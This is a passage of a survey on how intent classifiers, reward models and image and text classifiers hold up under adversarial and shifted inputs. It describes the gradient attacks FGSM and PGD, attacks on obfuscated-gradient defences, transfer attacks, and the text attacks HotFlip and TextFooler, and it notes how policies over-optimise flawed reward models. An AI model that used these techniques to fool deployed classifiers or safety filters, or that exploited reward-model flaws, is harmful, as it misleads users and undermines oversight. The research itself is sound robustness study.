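# How robust are learned models of user intent to adversarial and unfamiliar inputs?

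## What is a model of user intent, and what would make it robust?

A model of user intent is software that estimates what a person wants from evidence such as a typed request, a choice between two answers, a history of clicks or a pattern of electrical activity in the brain. It learns to make these estimates from examples, not from hand-written rules. Such models are used in banking chatbots, video feeds, prosthetic hands and the training of large language models (programs that generate text, such as the one behind ChatGPT). Each field has its own name for them, and "intent model" here covers them all. An intent model is robust to the extent that its estimates stay correct when someone deliberately alters its inputs or when the inputs differ from its training examples.

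The kinds of model differ in their inputs and outputs. An intent classifier takes a request and returns one purpose from a fixed list. For *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019), Larson, Mahendran and colleagues collected 22,500 requests covering 150 purposes. For instance, "Move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" belongs under "transfer". They added 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing", which are reasonable things to say to an assistant but match none of the 150 purposes.

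A preference model predicts which of several options a person would prefer. In work on language models, the usual version is a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers train it on comparisons by human annotators, then often use its score as the target when training a language model, which is called the policy.

Recommenders use a person's past behaviour to rank posts, videos or products. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes them as usually trained to predict clicks, views and engagement, on the assumption that behaviour is a fair proxy for what users want. Decoders of body signals turn measurements from the brain or muscles into commands, such as "close the hand". Goal inference works backwards from a record of actions, such as a driver's route, to the goal that would make those actions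 sensible. This requires an assumption about how people choose, and researchers call it misspecification when that assumption is wrong.

### From scores to preferences

Reward models learn from comparisons, so they need a rule that turns two scores into a probability. The common choice is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

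P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the model so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices the annotators made.

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the formula gives a 0.73 probability that A is preferred. Now someone rewords A without changing its meaning, and its score drops to 0.5. The difference becomes −0.5, the probability falls to 0.38, and the model ranks B first, though a human reader would see no reason for the reversal.

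The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the rewording had lowered both scores by 1.5, the probability would have stayed at 0.73. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of altered inputs for reward models, relies on this in its definition of robustness. Wrapping a response in quotation marks arguably makes its style worse, so a lower score might be fair. But if both responses get the same quotation marks, the better one should still score higher, so Wu and colleagues look mainly at whether the order stays the same.

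A larger gap also means the scores can shift more before the verdict changes. A gap of 0.1 gives A a probability of about 0.52, and a trivial edit can eliminate a gap that small. So a reward model can do well on a standard test even if the gaps behind many of its correct verdicts are very small.

### Altered inputs and unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial input is one that a person or program found by searching for an input on which the model errs. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers a broad definition of "adversarial example", in which the change to the input need not be small or hard to notice, and the attempt need not succeed. If only successful attempts counted, every model's error rate on adversarial inputs would be 100% by definition.

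Experiments mostly use something narrower. The experimenter starts with an ordinary input that the model handles correctly and applies a perturbation, which is a change limited in size or required to preserve the meaning. For images, the limit is often a number, such as the most that any pixel may change. Text has no comparable measure. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that text is discrete and that adversarial text has to respect the meaning of the original. One of the paraphrases in *reWordBench* turns "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", which changes much of the wording but keeps the meaning. Adding "not" to a request to cancel an order is a far smaller edit, but it reverses the request.

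Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can happen without anyone looking for inputs that make the model fail or intending harm. An input is out-of-distribution if its kind was rare or absent in the training data. For intent models, the requests, the responses and the people can each change separately, so it helps to identify which of them has shifted.

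*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) isolates the first two. It shifts the requests by moving a model from one summarisation dataset to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It shifts the responses by keeping the same distribution of prompts but taking answers from a different source, the language model Llama 3 8B.

Changes to the prompt and changes to the response affect accuracy by different amounts. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took an openly available reward model that judges English summaries and translated either the source texts (the prompts) or the summaries (the responses) into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with foreign prompts and 65.7% with foreign responses. One likely reason is that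 the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one response's score from the other's, and because both responses share the prompt, a distortion it causes can partly cancel. The study covers one older model on one task, and translation is a crude kind of shift, but the asymmetry is a reason to report accuracy separately for prompt shifts and response shifts.

The population of users can also shift. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rule-based translation to put a set of comparisons into African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. All 17 reward models they tested became less accurate, by an average of 4 percentage points. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model ranked a refusal above a reply that disclosed the PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the prompt and both replies were translated.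 Speakers of the dialect had rated part of the translation method as good at preserving meaning but only moderately natural, so some of the loss in accuracy may come from stilted text rather than the dialect itself.

A new population may also want different things. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) compared one general-purpose reward model with the choices of people in seven countries. The model matched 64.1% of choices in South Africa and 51.6% in Mexico, while chance would give about 50%. Participants held their own conversations, so differences in topic, as well as in preference, could explain part of the variation between countries.

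### Average error, worst-case error and two opposite faults

Average error is the share of mistakes on inputs that arrive at random from some source. Worst-case error asks a harsher question of each input: does any permitted alteration of it produce a mistake? Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write it for a classifier f as

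worst-case error = average over (x, y) of the maximum, over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, of [f(x + Δ) ≠ y]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, Δ a perturbation and ε the limit on its size. The square bracket equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right, so an input counts as a failure if even one perturbation succeeds. For text, a set of acceptable rewordings replaces the size limit.

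A model's average error and worst-case error can be very different. Suppose every request has 100 acceptable paraphrases, and a classifier has an independent 1% chance of misclassifying each one. Its average error is 1%. Its worst-case error, the chance that it misclassifies at least one of the 100 paraphrases of a given request, is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real failures tend to cluster on difficult requests, which would lower the worst-case error, though seldom to anywhere near the average.

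There are too many possible inputs to search exhaustively for failures, so a measured attack success rate is usually only a lower bound on the worst case. Many robustness results don't measure the worst case. *reWordBench*, for example, applies the same 28 transformations to every model and reports average accuracy across them. Wu and colleagues expect that transformations tailored to a particular model would lower accuracy more.

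Besides reacting to changes that leave the meaning intact, a model can ignore changes that alter it, as when a classifier assigns the same intent to "cancel my booking" and "don't cancel my booking". Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that image networks have both faults. Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 for human readers, but an overly insensitive classifier still outputs 3. They argue that reducing one fault can worsen the other, because a model that ignores every change below a certain size will also ignore the small changes that matter.

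*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) distinguishes attributes that make a response better, such as factual accuracy and relevance, from attributes that only correlated with better responses in the training data, such as length and formatting. A reward model's score should change with the first group but not the second. Stability alone is a poor goal, since a reward model that gave every response the same score would be stable but useless.

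### Where hard inputs come from

The most familiar source of adversarial inputs is an outside attacker, such as a user who wants a forbidden request to pass as harmless or a seller who wants a product at the top of everyone's feed. NIST classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can calculate which change to an input will most degrade its performance. A black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Testers make the strong assumption of full knowledge to see the worst case.

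Ordinary use produces hard inputs without any attacker. People make typing errors, speech recognition produces wrong words, and companies launch products that aren't in the training data. Larson and colleagues call out-of-scope requests inevitable, because most users do not know exactly what a system can do. Average error on the new inputs is more useful here than worst-case error. A phrase that the model gets wrong but that appears only once in ten million requests does little harm, unless the mistake is serious.

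The remaining source is a policy that developers train, or select, to score well on a reward model. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whatever the reason for the score. If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy drifts towards long answers, even without an attacker. The simplest form of this pressure is best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one that scores highest. Srivastava and colleagues point out that rare misleading features typically appear when N is large. For example, a flaw found in one response in a thousand has a 0.4% chance of appearing among 4 candidates and an 86% chance among 2,000. If the reward model overrates the flaw, selection will tend to pick a response that has it.

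A policy's responses also don't have to preserve the meaning of an original text, as an attacker's changes usually do. If the policy is optimised hard enough, the score can keep rising while the true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

### Why intent has no clear answer key

All these definitions assume that there is a correct answer. That is usually a safe assumption for images, since most people can tell a 3 from a 5. Tramèr and colleagues assume a "labeling oracle" that gives the true label of any image. In their experiments, a group of people stands in for the oracle, and a new label counts only if at least 70% of them agree on it.

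Intent classifiers come closest to that situation because their list of purposes is fixed, but it can still be hard to tell whether a request falls outside the list. When Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers for requests outside the 150 purposes, only about 69% of the responses qualified, and sorting the rest took expert knowledge of the list.

Reward models do much worse. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two collections of human comparisons and found that annotators preferred different responses in about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as how long or how technical an answer should be, or a prompt open to several readings. Annotator mistakes accounted for only a small share. Yet standard reward models scored one response above the other by about as much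 when annotators were divided as when they agreed.

Better annotation instructions can reduce some disagreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) introduced a test set for reward models that judge answers about images as well as text. After its annotation instructions were rewritten, the share of responses on whose correctness the expert annotators all agreed rose from 61% to 75%. They still disagreed about a quarter of the responses, even though correctness is a comparatively factual question.

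Recommenders learn from users' behavior, which may not reflect what users value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, observe that a person may reply to a post out of anger or watch a video out of temptation, and value neither. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. They then build a mathematical model of a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side, in which time spent on a platform can rise while the user's benefit, as judged by the reflective side, falls. The model shows that this can happen but not how often. A recommender could therefore predict every click correctly, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, and still be wrong about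 what the person wants.

Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by checking a model for consistency. If two inputs mean the same thing, the model should treat them alike, whichever answer is right. This test requires agreement only on whether the inputs mean the same thing, which is easier to get than agreement on what people want. It can't detect a model that is consistently wrong.

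## What do adversarial and shifted inputs do to image classifiers?

Image classifiers are well suited to consistency tests. If each pixel in a photograph changes by at most a few brightness levels, people will nearly always see the same object, so if the classifier changes its label, the new label is almost certainly wrong. Researchers therefore first developed ways to find adversarial inputs using images, and many of the attacks they later tried on intent models are based on that work.

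Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier give an image a chosen wrong label. They found changes that worked for every network and image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. They got AlexNet, then a leading classifier for ImageNet (photographs sorted into 1,000 categories), to label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich".

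Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but 51% of the classifications were still correct.

### The fast gradient sign method

The 2013 search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step:

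x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's learned weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. During training, a developer computes how the loss depends on each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss depends on each pixel (the gradient ∇ₓL), and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's effect, so every pixel moves by the full allowance ε, brighter or darker, whichever raises the loss.

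The attack can ignore the size of each gradient entry because each pixel may change by up to ε, regardless of the others. If the loss is roughly linear in the pixels, even a pixel with a weak effect should change by the full ε.

A linear example shows how these weak effects add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, with each weight either 0.5 or −0.5. An attacker moves each input by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each move lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, for a total of 5. If the directions are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is 0.005 × √1000, or about 0.16. If the score starts at 2 and a logistic function converts it to a probability, the attack lowers that probability from 0.88 to 0.05. A typical random change leaves it between about 0.86 and 0.90.

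With n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst-case change is ε·m·n, while the change from random noise grows only with the square root of n. If the weights are equal in size, the worst-case change is about 32 times larger for 1,000 inputs and nearly 390 times larger for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 inputs. Testing a model with random noise is therefore a poor way to measure its worst case.

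Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. Changes of that size are plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

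### Projected gradient descent and the min-max objective

Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original image is only a rough guide to the loss a little further away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, if a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit, and a tester can restart it several times and keep the most damaging result.

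Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single objective:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. The formula is the worst-case error from the previous section, with a loss in place of the count of errors because training needs a gradient. In this method, called adversarial training, the developer runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, then updates the weights using the altered images with their correct labels. Developers have since adapted the method to reward models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024)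 reports that, with a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the highest possible loss near an image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The experiment doesn't rule out rare points with much higher loss that such attacks seldom reach.

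On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the one-step attack. The adversarially trained network reached 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the study. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, was much harder. The limit there was 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by at most 8. With ordinary training, the network got 95.2% of unaltered pictures right. With adversarial training, the same kind of network got 87.3% of unaltered pictures right and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

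Robustness depends heavily on the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step adversarial images with a large perturbation limit, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that the one-step method produces but had no resistance to PGD. Very small networks trained against PGD put every image in the same class. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded the limit used in training.

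### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The usual reference is RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public ranking that tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 networks in the ranking with ordinary classifiers. The figures below are for the most robust network on each dataset, and the last column gives the best ordinary classifier of any design. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

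| Dataset and limit per colour value | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All three records date from 2024. Bunzel notes that the ranking had no newer model when he wrote in July 2026, so it shows no progress in 2025 or 2026, although better networks may exist outside it. Some entries in the ImageNet ranking are also related, so it contains fewer independent results than entries. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) drew on its 24 highest-ranked models as of February 2025. Seven of them were ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, smaller variants of those two networks, or models built on top of them.

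The last column somewhat overstates how much robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered images, because the best ordinary classifiers have stronger designs and often more training data. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet network with an ordinary one of the same design, the robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. Ordinary training gives no protection at these limits. An older copy of the RobustBench ranking lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack.

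Some of the remaining errors come from invalid test pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, then asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 altered pictures that the network got wrong. They judged 727 of these invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a clear picture of something else. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rose to 79.49%. They estimated that average human accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. That estimate is rough because the three people were members of the research team, but the results show that an attack can change what a picture shows while staying within the limit on pixel changes.

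### Why defences that looked strong collapsed

Many published defences did well in their own tests and then failed against a better attack. The older RobustBench ranking includes four defences, from 2019 and 2020 papers, that correctly classify around 90% of unaltered pictures but between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack.

The usual cause is that the defence damages the gradient without fixing the classifier's errors. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to find adversarial images. The attack fails and the tester reports that the model is robust, but the adversarial images still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by computing the gradient as if that step were absent, then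 testing the resulting changes on the real system. If the defence relies on random cropping or resizing, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a single conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly. By 2020 researchers knew they should test their defences with attacks designed specifically against them, and many did. Tramèr, Carlini and others then showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that thirteen defences tested this way could still be circumvented, which suggests that researchers rarely attack their own defences hard enough.

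Adversarial training has held up better. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and RobustBench lists their method at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a later and stronger attack. The method changes how the network responds to inputs near each image, so it doesn't depend on a broken gradient that an attacker could work around.

AutoAttack is a fixed procedure and cannot adapt to an unusual defence, so RobustBench restricts which models it accepts, for example by excluding those with random steps. A high score under a standard attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a model with unusual components than for a plain network. This also applies to intent models, where many tests use a single attack borrowed from another study.

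### New photographs and corrupted images

Image classifiers can also lose accuracy when nobody is attacking them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. Their ranking barely changed, which counts against the idea that developers had simply tuned their models to the old test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

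Much of the drop may come from how they selected the photographs. They used crowd workers' judgments to match the difficulty of the old set, and noise in those judgments introduced a shift between the two sets. After correcting for the noise, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that only about 3.6 points of an average drop of 11.7 remained unexplained.

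ImageNet-C tests a cruder kind of shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions, including blur, snow and heavy compression, to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. The benchmark measures average error, not worst-case error. They found that networks developed a few years after AlexNet were much more accurate, but lost barely less accuracy to corruption relative to their accuracy on clean pictures.

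Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that robustness to synthetic changes, including adversarial ones, carried over little or not at all to natural shifts, such as those in new photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped in several cases, and it did not help uniformly.

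Large pretrained models can lose less accuracy on shifted images than ordinary networks do. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Its largest version matched an ordinary network, ResNet-101, on ImageNet at 76.2%, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. CLIP scored 70.1% on ImageNetV2, compared with 64.3% for ResNet-101, and 60.2% on sketches of the same objects, compared with 25.2%. It is hard to say how much of this advantage is robustness to unfamiliar inputs and how much is familiarity, since a collection that large contains plenty of sketches.

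Scale alone doesn't guarantee robustness either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes ImageNet-C results for 36 models, many of them pretrained on very large datasets. Several of the smaller CLIP models scored close to an ordinary ResNet-50, while the largest DINOv2 models, which learn from images without labels, did far better.

### Three explanations of adversarial images

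Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this vulnerability to local linearity. Designers build networks largely from linear pieces because these are easy to train, but a nearly linear function of many inputs is vulnerable to the attack in the worked example. The success of a one-step attack supports this explanation, since a straight step would often miss if the loss curved sharply. A control experiment also supports it. Training on one-step adversarial digits cut the network's error on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%.

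*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by computing where a network's output bends along a straight line through the input space. An image and its adversarial version lay in different linear pieces, and the line between them crossed more bends than a line in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation, which goes a little too far, because an output that bends slightly many times can still be nearly linear overall. But one-step training fails against PGD, which shows that curvature matters when larger perturbations are allowed. Linearity also doesn't explain why a network gives so much weight to patterns that people can't see.

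*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to faint patterns in images that do predict the label. The paper argues that training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use these patterns. People don't use them, and a small perturbation can reverse them.

Their main experiment slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training picture until a trained network assigned it a different class, then relabelled the picture with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone. When the wrong classes had been chosen at random, the new network classified unaltered test pictures with 63% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The only link between the training pictures and their labels was the faint pattern that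 the attack had added, so that pattern must carry real information about the classes.

This account also helps explain why robust networks lose some accuracy, since they have to ignore patterns that are useful but fragile. It also fits the human study, in which most participants made the same wrong choice as the network on 39% of the invalid pictures from Bartoldson and colleagues. This would be expected if a robust network relies more on what people can see.

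Predictive patterns explain many adversarial images, perhaps most of those that ordinary attacks find, but an attack can succeed without them. In a published reply, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial images that fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures. Those images seem to exploit faults specific to that one network.

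The remaining explanation is a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, in a simple mathematical model, one example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs more examples as the number of values in each input grows. Results on real images are consistent with this. In the older RobustBench ranking, two networks of the same design from October 2020 reached 65.87% accuracy under attack with extra training images and 57.14% without them.

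But adding more data brings diminishing returns. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million distinct synthetic images, compared with 50,000 in CIFAR-10's own training set, and beat the previous record by about 3 points. They fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The forecast extrapolates far beyond those runs and assumes the same training method and family of networks. More data clearly helps, but this evidence suggests it won't close the gap without better methods.

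These accounts are compatible. The network relies on fragile patterns, linearity helps to explain why a small change to the input can reverse them, and a lack of data is one reason why training doesn't find sturdier ones.

### Why one altered image can fool several models

Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that adversarial images transfer to other networks. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of digits altered just enough to fool the first. When they enlarged the same changes to 0.1 per pixel, its error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused an error rate of 2.7%. The two networks shared no training images, so their common weakness must come from the task or the design.

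On the linear account, networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so an input altered to fool one will often fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a neural network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Averaging models doesn't remove a weakness they share. An ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 87.9% of the digits altered to fool just one of its members. Shared weaknesses would also follow from Ilyas and colleagues' account, because networks that learn from similar data will tend to pick up the same fragile patterns.

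How well an attack transfers from one network to another depends on how both were trained. In CIFAR-10 tests by Mądry and colleagues, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures and 86.0% of pictures altered to fool an ordinarily trained copy. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% on pictures altered to fool a separate adversarially trained copy, and to 50.0% under a direct attack of the same strength.

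*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports a starker case with ImageNet classifiers. An adversarially trained DenseNet-201 correctly classified 64% of unaltered images, 47% of images made to fool an ordinary network of the same family, and 7% of images made to fool a robust network of that family. Attacks made on robust networks also worked better against most of the ordinary classifiers than attacks made on ordinary networks. A likely reason is that robust networks no longer use many of the fragile patterns, so an attack on one has to change something that other robust networks also use. A defence tested only with images made on ordinary networks can therefore look much stronger than it is.

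Large general-purpose models may also be vulnerable. GPT-4 correctly classified 44% of the 2,629 altered pictures that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network, though the alterations weren't designed to fool GPT-4. Some of those pictures no longer showed the original object, and the study includes no score for GPT-4 on the unaltered versions, so it's unclear how many of its mistakes the attack caused.

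Transfer gives attackers a practical way to fool a system they cannot inspect. They can train or download a similar model, attack it with full knowledge of its weights, and submit the resulting images to the real target. Keeping the target's weights secret makes this attack less reliable but does not prevent it. The same applies to a preference model that takes images as input.

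## What do altered and unfamiliar inputs do to language classifiers?

Intent classifiers are language classifiers, and reward models are closely related, so tests on text are more relevant to both than tests on photographs. Attackers also have less freedom with text. They can make a pixel 1% brighter, but to change text they have to replace, add or remove whole characters or words, and a reader can see every change.

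Since no edit is invisible, testers need another way to decide which edits are fair. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, propose four kinds of constraint and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, and replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the grammar. Heavy misspelling leaves too little of the original string. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader would suspect tampering. An attack need not satisfy all four constraints. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while other attackers can tolerate typing errors.

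An edit that preserves the meaning can still change the correct label. "Wherefore" means "why", but replacing one with the other can change the label if the task is to tell Early Modern English from Modern English.

### How programs search for damaging edits

Typing errors are the simplest edits, and people usually don't notice them. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) attacked a classifier that judged whether a text was positive or negative. It was built on BERT, a 2018 language model that many later studies also use. One well-chosen character edit per text lowered its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Using a separate model to correct the words before classification raised accuracy to 75%.

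Accidental errors also do harm. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) imitated keyboard mistakes and found that hitting the wrong key did more damage than inserting or deleting a letter, and that errors in informative words did the most. Both studies tested sentiment, and *Adv-BERT* also tested question answering, but neither tested requests to an assistant. Such requests are often only a few words long, so they have fewer informative words to make up for a misspelled one.

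An attacker with access to the model's internals can find damaging edits with the gradient, as in the image attacks. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, worked with a classifier that receives each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the letter. Replacing letter a with letter b moves the 1, so the gradient gives an estimate of the effect:

estimated change in loss = ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

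One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every letter at every position. A 200-character news item, with an alphabet of 70 symbols, has 13,800 possible single substitutions, which an attacker without the gradient would have to try one at a time. To make several edits, HotFlip keeps a shortlist of promising combinations and recalculates the gradient after each change.

The classifier sorted news into four topics. When HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the South African township of Soweto, the predicted topic changed from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", with 95%. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of items. Adversarial training lowered this to 69.3%, while training on randomly chosen character changes lowered it only to 95.6%. Crowd workers sorted the altered items almost as accurately as the originals (85.7% against 87.5%), so people could still tell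 the topic after the edits.

Fooling a classifier by replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to be close in meaning to the original and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. They could then fool a sentiment classifier with one or two replacements on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one, HotFlip changed "good" to "terrific" in a sentence that called "Enigma" a good name for an "obtuse and unapproachable" film. The more positive word probably made the negative review look positive.

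*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reports far higher success rates with TextFooler, an attack that needs only the classifier's answers and confidence scores. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to see how much the score for the correct label drops, then works through the words from most to least influential. For each word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards those that are a different part of speech or make the sentence too different from the original. It measures that difference by comparing lists of numbers that a separate model produces for the two sentences. If a remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, TextFooler uses it and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves to the next word.

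The table gives BERT's accuracy on three tasks. For the last column, the program replaced the same share of words with synonyms but chose the words at random.

| Task | Words replaced | Unaltered text | TextFooler | Randomly chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 16.7% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| Topic of news items | 22.0% | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 18.5% | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

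As with images, changes that target a model's weak points do far more damage than random changes of the same size. But random replacement also lowered BERT's score by 13 to 30 points, which suggests that some of the replacements may have been bad synonyms.

### Does the altered text still mean the same thing?

Jin and colleagues had two human judges per task compare the original and altered sentences. The judges' labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% for sentence pairs, and they rated most altered sentences as similar to the originals. The paper also lists failures, such as TextFooler turning "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other". It notes that a harmless-looking swap can change the right answer when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "a kid is running"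 follows from a sentence about a kid with a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not.

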